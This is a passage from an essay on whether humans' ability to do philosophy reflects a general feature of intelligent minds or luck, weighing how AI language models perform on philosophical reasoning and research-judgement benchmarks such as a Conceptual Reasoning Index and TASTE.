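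These studies test whether people who chose philosophy are good reasoners. It is harder to test whether good reasoners are more likely to get philosophical questions right, because nobody agrees on the answers. One indirect test is whether reflective people tend to reach the same conclusions. Byrd's *Great Minds do not Think Alike* reports two studies with 1,299 participants, some of them philosophers. People who did better on reflection tests were more likely to be atheists, and more likely to accept harming one person to save several. But most of the links between reflection and philosophical views could no longer be detected once Byrd controlled for other differences between people, such as education and personality. Those links may still exist, but good reasoning doesn't seem to lead people very strongly towards the same answers.

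A better test would use philosophical questions that were once open but now have answers. Researchers could describe Pacioli's unfinished game to children who have never studied probability, and see whether their scores on other reasoning tests predict which of them divide the stakes correctly. The question has a correct answer, but the children would have no method for finding it, just as Pascal had none in 1654. But they would have an advantage over him, because they have grown up hearing about chances and percentages.

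### Minds that learned from us

We can now look at AI systems as examples of minds that evolution didn't make. Most of the impressive ones are language models, which first learn to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, including the works of Hume and Kant and many essays about them. If a model then writes a good essay about free will, we learn that a machine can copy a human ability, which all three explanations allow.

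We can illustrate how much this matters with made-up numbers. Suppose we start by giving each explanation a probability of one third, treating the three as mutually exclusive even though they overlap. Then a machine that is excellent at science but has never met any human philosophy makes philosophical progress. We might have given this result a probability of 0.9 if the near-universal explanation is true, 0.5 if the side-effect explanation is true and 0.05 if the luck explanation is true. By Bayes's theorem, the probability of the near-universal explanation rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.05), or 62 per cent, and the probability of the luck explanation falls to 3 per cent.

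If the machine had learned from our philosophy, those three figures might be 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8, because it could borrow our methods however rare the ability to invent them is. Its success would then leave the three explanations almost where they started. The same assumptions also tell us what to conclude if either machine fails:

| Result (illustrative figures only) | Near-universal | Side-effect | Luck |
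|---|---|---|---|
| Never met human philosophy, makes progress | 62% | 34% | 3% |
| Never met human philosophy, makes none | 6% | 32% | 61% |
| Learned from human philosophy, makes progress | 36% | 34% | 30% |
| Learned from human philosophy, makes none | 14% | 29% | 57% |

If a machine has been trained on human philosophy, its failure to do philosophy would be much more informative than its success. We would expect it to succeed under any of the explanations, and especially if nearly all intelligent minds can do philosophy. That explanation would be hard to reconcile with a machine that solved famous problems in mathematics but couldn't do philosophy, even with the whole human literature to imitate.

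The experiment in the first two rows would be the most informative, but it would be very hard to run. The developers would have to keep philosophy out of the training text, which is difficult because philosophy is nearly everywhere. Statistics textbooks are full of ideas that began with Pascal, judges discuss how much evidence is enough, and journalists describe things as probable. If the developers removed all of this, the remaining text might not be enough to produce a good scientist.

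Researchers could instead remove everything connected with one discovery from a model's training data and see whether the model makes the discovery again. For example, a model that had never seen any probability theory could try to divide the stakes in Pacioli's game. If it succeeded without hints, it would have done something very like what Pascal and Fermat did. But it would have started with human ideas about fairness and chance, so this would be weaker evidence than success by a machine that had learned nothing from us.

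Bentham's Bulldog, the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, suggests that even if a mind has to feel pain to understand why it is bad, this may not matter much in practice, because AIs pick up many of our intuitions from human writing, and current models already agree that pointless, intense pain is bad. That may reassure anyone who wants AIs to share our values. But we can't use the agreement as evidence that other minds would discover the badness of pain for themselves, because the models learned from human writing that already describes pain as bad.

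### Whether philosophy comes by default

In an August 2026 guest post, written while he was a visiting scholar at the research group Forethought, Adelstein suggests that AIs might become good at philosophy without anyone finding a special way to teach them, as humans seem to have done. Getting Newcomb's problem right didn't help our ancestors have more children, but natural selection produced a general ability to reason, which people later used to discover philosophical truths. If a superintelligent machine needs a similar ability, it may be good at philosophy too.

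He adds that developers have an advantage over evolution because they will be trying, at least in part, to build AIs that think clearly about important subjects. He thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He is less sure that this would happen by default, and could see it going either way.

Whether the comparison with evolution helps us predict what AIs will be like depends on why humans can do philosophy. If nearly all intelligent minds can do it, humans are a fair sample and we should expect AIs to be similar. If humans were lucky, their success is poor evidence about AIs, just as a lottery winner's success is poor evidence that buying tickets is a good way to get rich. So Adelstein's argument can't be evidence against luck, because it works only if luck is the wrong explanation.

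Dai expects AIs' philosophical ability to lag behind their other abilities. In January 2024 he compared it to the hands in AI-generated pictures, which often had six fingers even when everything else looked right. Image generators have since become much better at hands, but anyone can spot an extra finger, and Dai's worry is partly that people often can't recognise a mistake in philosophy. In a June 2026 interview, he and Forethought discussed whether AIs' philosophical and strategic competence would inevitably lag dangerously behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science.

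One of Dai's reasons is that he thinks science and philosophy use different methods, so he would find it suspicious if the same way of building AIs happened to work equally well for both. Williamson, who regards philosophy as one more science, would presumably be less surprised. Another of Dai's reasons is that few people are working on the problem. He has remarked that in a saner civilisation, many philosophy professors would be helping AI researchers improve their systems' philosophical reasoning.

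Much of the disagreement is about whether people can recognise good philosophy. Adelstein thinks we are better at recognising it than at producing it. For example, it is easier to see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit's work was excellent than to match it. On this view, philosophers could train AIs to be a little better than themselves, those AIs could judge the next generation, and so on. Dai thinks humans often can't tell good philosophy from bad, and cites the many philosophers who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Philosophers are split on that problem, so many of them are wrong whichever answer is correct.

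In a discussion of Dai's view, someone argued that checking whether a chess move is the best one is no easier than finding the best move. This was a reply to the claim that checking an answer should always be much easier than finding it. Philosophy may be similar to chess, because an argument is good only if every objection to it has an answer that survives further objections. But we can see that a move loses the queen without examining every possible game, and Russell needed only one contradiction to show that Frege's system was wrong. So people may be able to reject a lot of bad philosophy without being able to identify the best.

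This dispute bears on the evolutionary puzzle because AI training resembles natural selection in one respect. After a model has learned from text, developers improve it largely by rewarding good results, and those rewards are most reliable when someone can check the results, for example by running a program or verifying a proof. Natural selection also improved our ancestors mainly at tasks where mistakes had consequences. In both cases we can ask whether an ability that developed with such feedback carries over to questions that lack it. Another of Dai's readers pointed out that an AI that decided 2 + 2 = 5 would accomplish little, whereas one with a mistaken ethical theory could do well.

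Adelstein describes a plan by Carl Shulman that would test this more directly. Developers would build several superintelligent AIs that reason in different ways. One might rely more on intuition, and another might more strongly prefer simple theories. The developers would see which did best at mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask it about philosophy.

If the most successful AIs agreed about philosophy and the others didn't, that would be some evidence that good general reasoning leads to particular philosophical answers. But the successful ones might agree because they had all been trained on the same books. Adelstein also admits that the best way to reason about questions we can check may not be the best way to reason about questions we can't. In ethics, for instance, a mind might need to start with the right intuitions, and being good at physics wouldn't provide them.

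Even if Dai is right that philosophy will lag, this wouldn't show that humans were lucky, because an AI might have the ability but never use it well if nobody rewarded it for doing so. Similarly, many people have presumably died without anyone finding out that they could have been good philosophers.

### How well current systems do

AI systems have become much better at mathematics in 2026. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of a model released in September, that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of extremely difficult problems. The model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. If being good at mathematics made a system good at philosophy, systems like this should be excellent philosophers.

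They don't seem to be, though they are far from hopeless. Adelstein thinks current models answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates but less well than doctoral students. That is one philosopher's impression, but there is now a more systematic measure. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combined three tests of how well models reason about questions that experiments and proofs can't settle:

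- The first, which counts for 60 per cent of the index, has 1,461 arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. Models rate how good each argument is, and score well if their ratings match those of human experts.
- The second, worth 20 per cent, checks whether a model's opinions are consistent. For example, it shouldn't think that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is on its own.
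- The third, also worth 20 per cent, has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, mostly about agents that face copies of themselves or accurate predictions of their own behaviour.

A model that guesses at random scores 0. The experts don't agree perfectly, so Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal model would score only about 85 on the first test and about 91 in total. In August 2026 the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with 73.6. Scores had been rising roughly in a straight line since late 2024.

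Claude Fable 5 got 98 per cent of the decision theory questions right, so it has little left to learn about which conclusions follow from which assumptions in cases like Newcomb's problem. Cooper and colleagues have another 130 questions about a model's attitudes in decision theory, but leave them out of the index. Those questions would show whether a model favours taking one box or two, and philosophers still disagree about which choice is right.

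The other two tests also have limits. A model can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong about everything, which is the problem Adelstein raised about reflection. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments, and although other experts mostly agreed with her, they might share some of her mistakes. If Carlsmith is right that different minds can reasonably do some philosophy differently, a model could also lose marks just for being different from us. Still, the results look like the work of a competent student who has read a lot of philosophy. On the made-up figures above, that should hardly change our minds about the three explanations.

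Judging which research is worth doing is another task where answers are hard to check, and models have done much worse at it. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had a model write proposals for AI safety research, then asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and rescored the proposals. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher was strongly confident and had scored one at least two points higher than the other. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researcher's preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would do so 77 per cent of the time.

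With so few pairs, each model's score could easily be ten points too high or too low. Fable 5 is therefore probably worse than the researchers, but its score is only just distinguishable from chance. Baig and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 5, which had the best score on conceptual reasoning, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of how well AIs carry out tasks on their own.

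The researchers themselves found the task difficult. Before they talked to each other, their estimated agreement was 53 per cent. After discussion, it was 68 per cent among strongly confident judgements, and it reached 77 per cent only when Baig and colleagues limited the comparison to pairs with large differences in score. Some disagreements arose because people misread a proposal the first time, and others were about whether a technique would work. This disagreement is a problem for Adelstein's claim that people are good at recognising better work than their own, though the results fit the idea that reasoning works best in conversation.

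Models seem to do much better when they can run experiments and learn from the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave them eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model chose each experiment, another program wrote the code and reported the results, and the model then chose what to try next. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best of the human experts, reaching the same standard with less than half as much computing. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its advantage runs from 1.15 to 4.37 times, so it may be only slightly better than the experts, but it seems clearly better than a coin toss.

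The same contrast appears in political science. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models identified broad directions about as well as human research communities, but were far worse at coming up with the particular ideas. A proposal that nobody published may still be good, however.

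TASTE is a poor substitute for a test of philosophical ability, although choosing a research project does resemble philosophy in one way: there is no established method, so experts can only give reasons and try to persuade each other. The proposals were for experiments, so someone could eventually run them and find out which was more useful, whereas no experiment will settle whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem. A person could also be an excellent judge of arguments but know too little about AI to guess which project would succeed.

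The answers counted as correct are also only the researchers' preferences, which they may have formed quickly. A reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and complained that the model did very little thinking and couldn't search the web. The results may not show what either the researchers or the model could do with more time. This seems a serious limitation in philosophy, where people can spend years on a question.

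Any result about current AIs may also be out of date soon. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 well-known claims about language models on newer systems. Of these, 22 no longer held and another 17 were much weaker. The claims that survived were mostly about preferences and judgement, so poor research judgement might last longer than most weaknesses. But seven of the ten claims about models as judges and reviewers had also weakened or no longer held.

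For now, AIs, like people, do best where someone can check the answers. We would roughly expect this if philosophy reuses abilities that developed for other purposes and becomes less reliable the further it gets from them. It's less clear that we would expect it if nearly every intelligent mind had a general talent for hard questions. But someone who thinks most minds have this talent could reply that companies have put far more effort into mathematics than into conceptual reasoning, where scores are still rising.

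We could test that reply by checking whether models keep getting better at philosophy when nobody trains them for it. There may not be much time to do this. Cooper and colleagues built their index because they want AIs to improve at this sort of reasoning, and they offer other researchers access to the collection of rated arguments. Once developers start rewarding models for good philosophy, we won't be able to use higher scores as evidence that models improve without such training.
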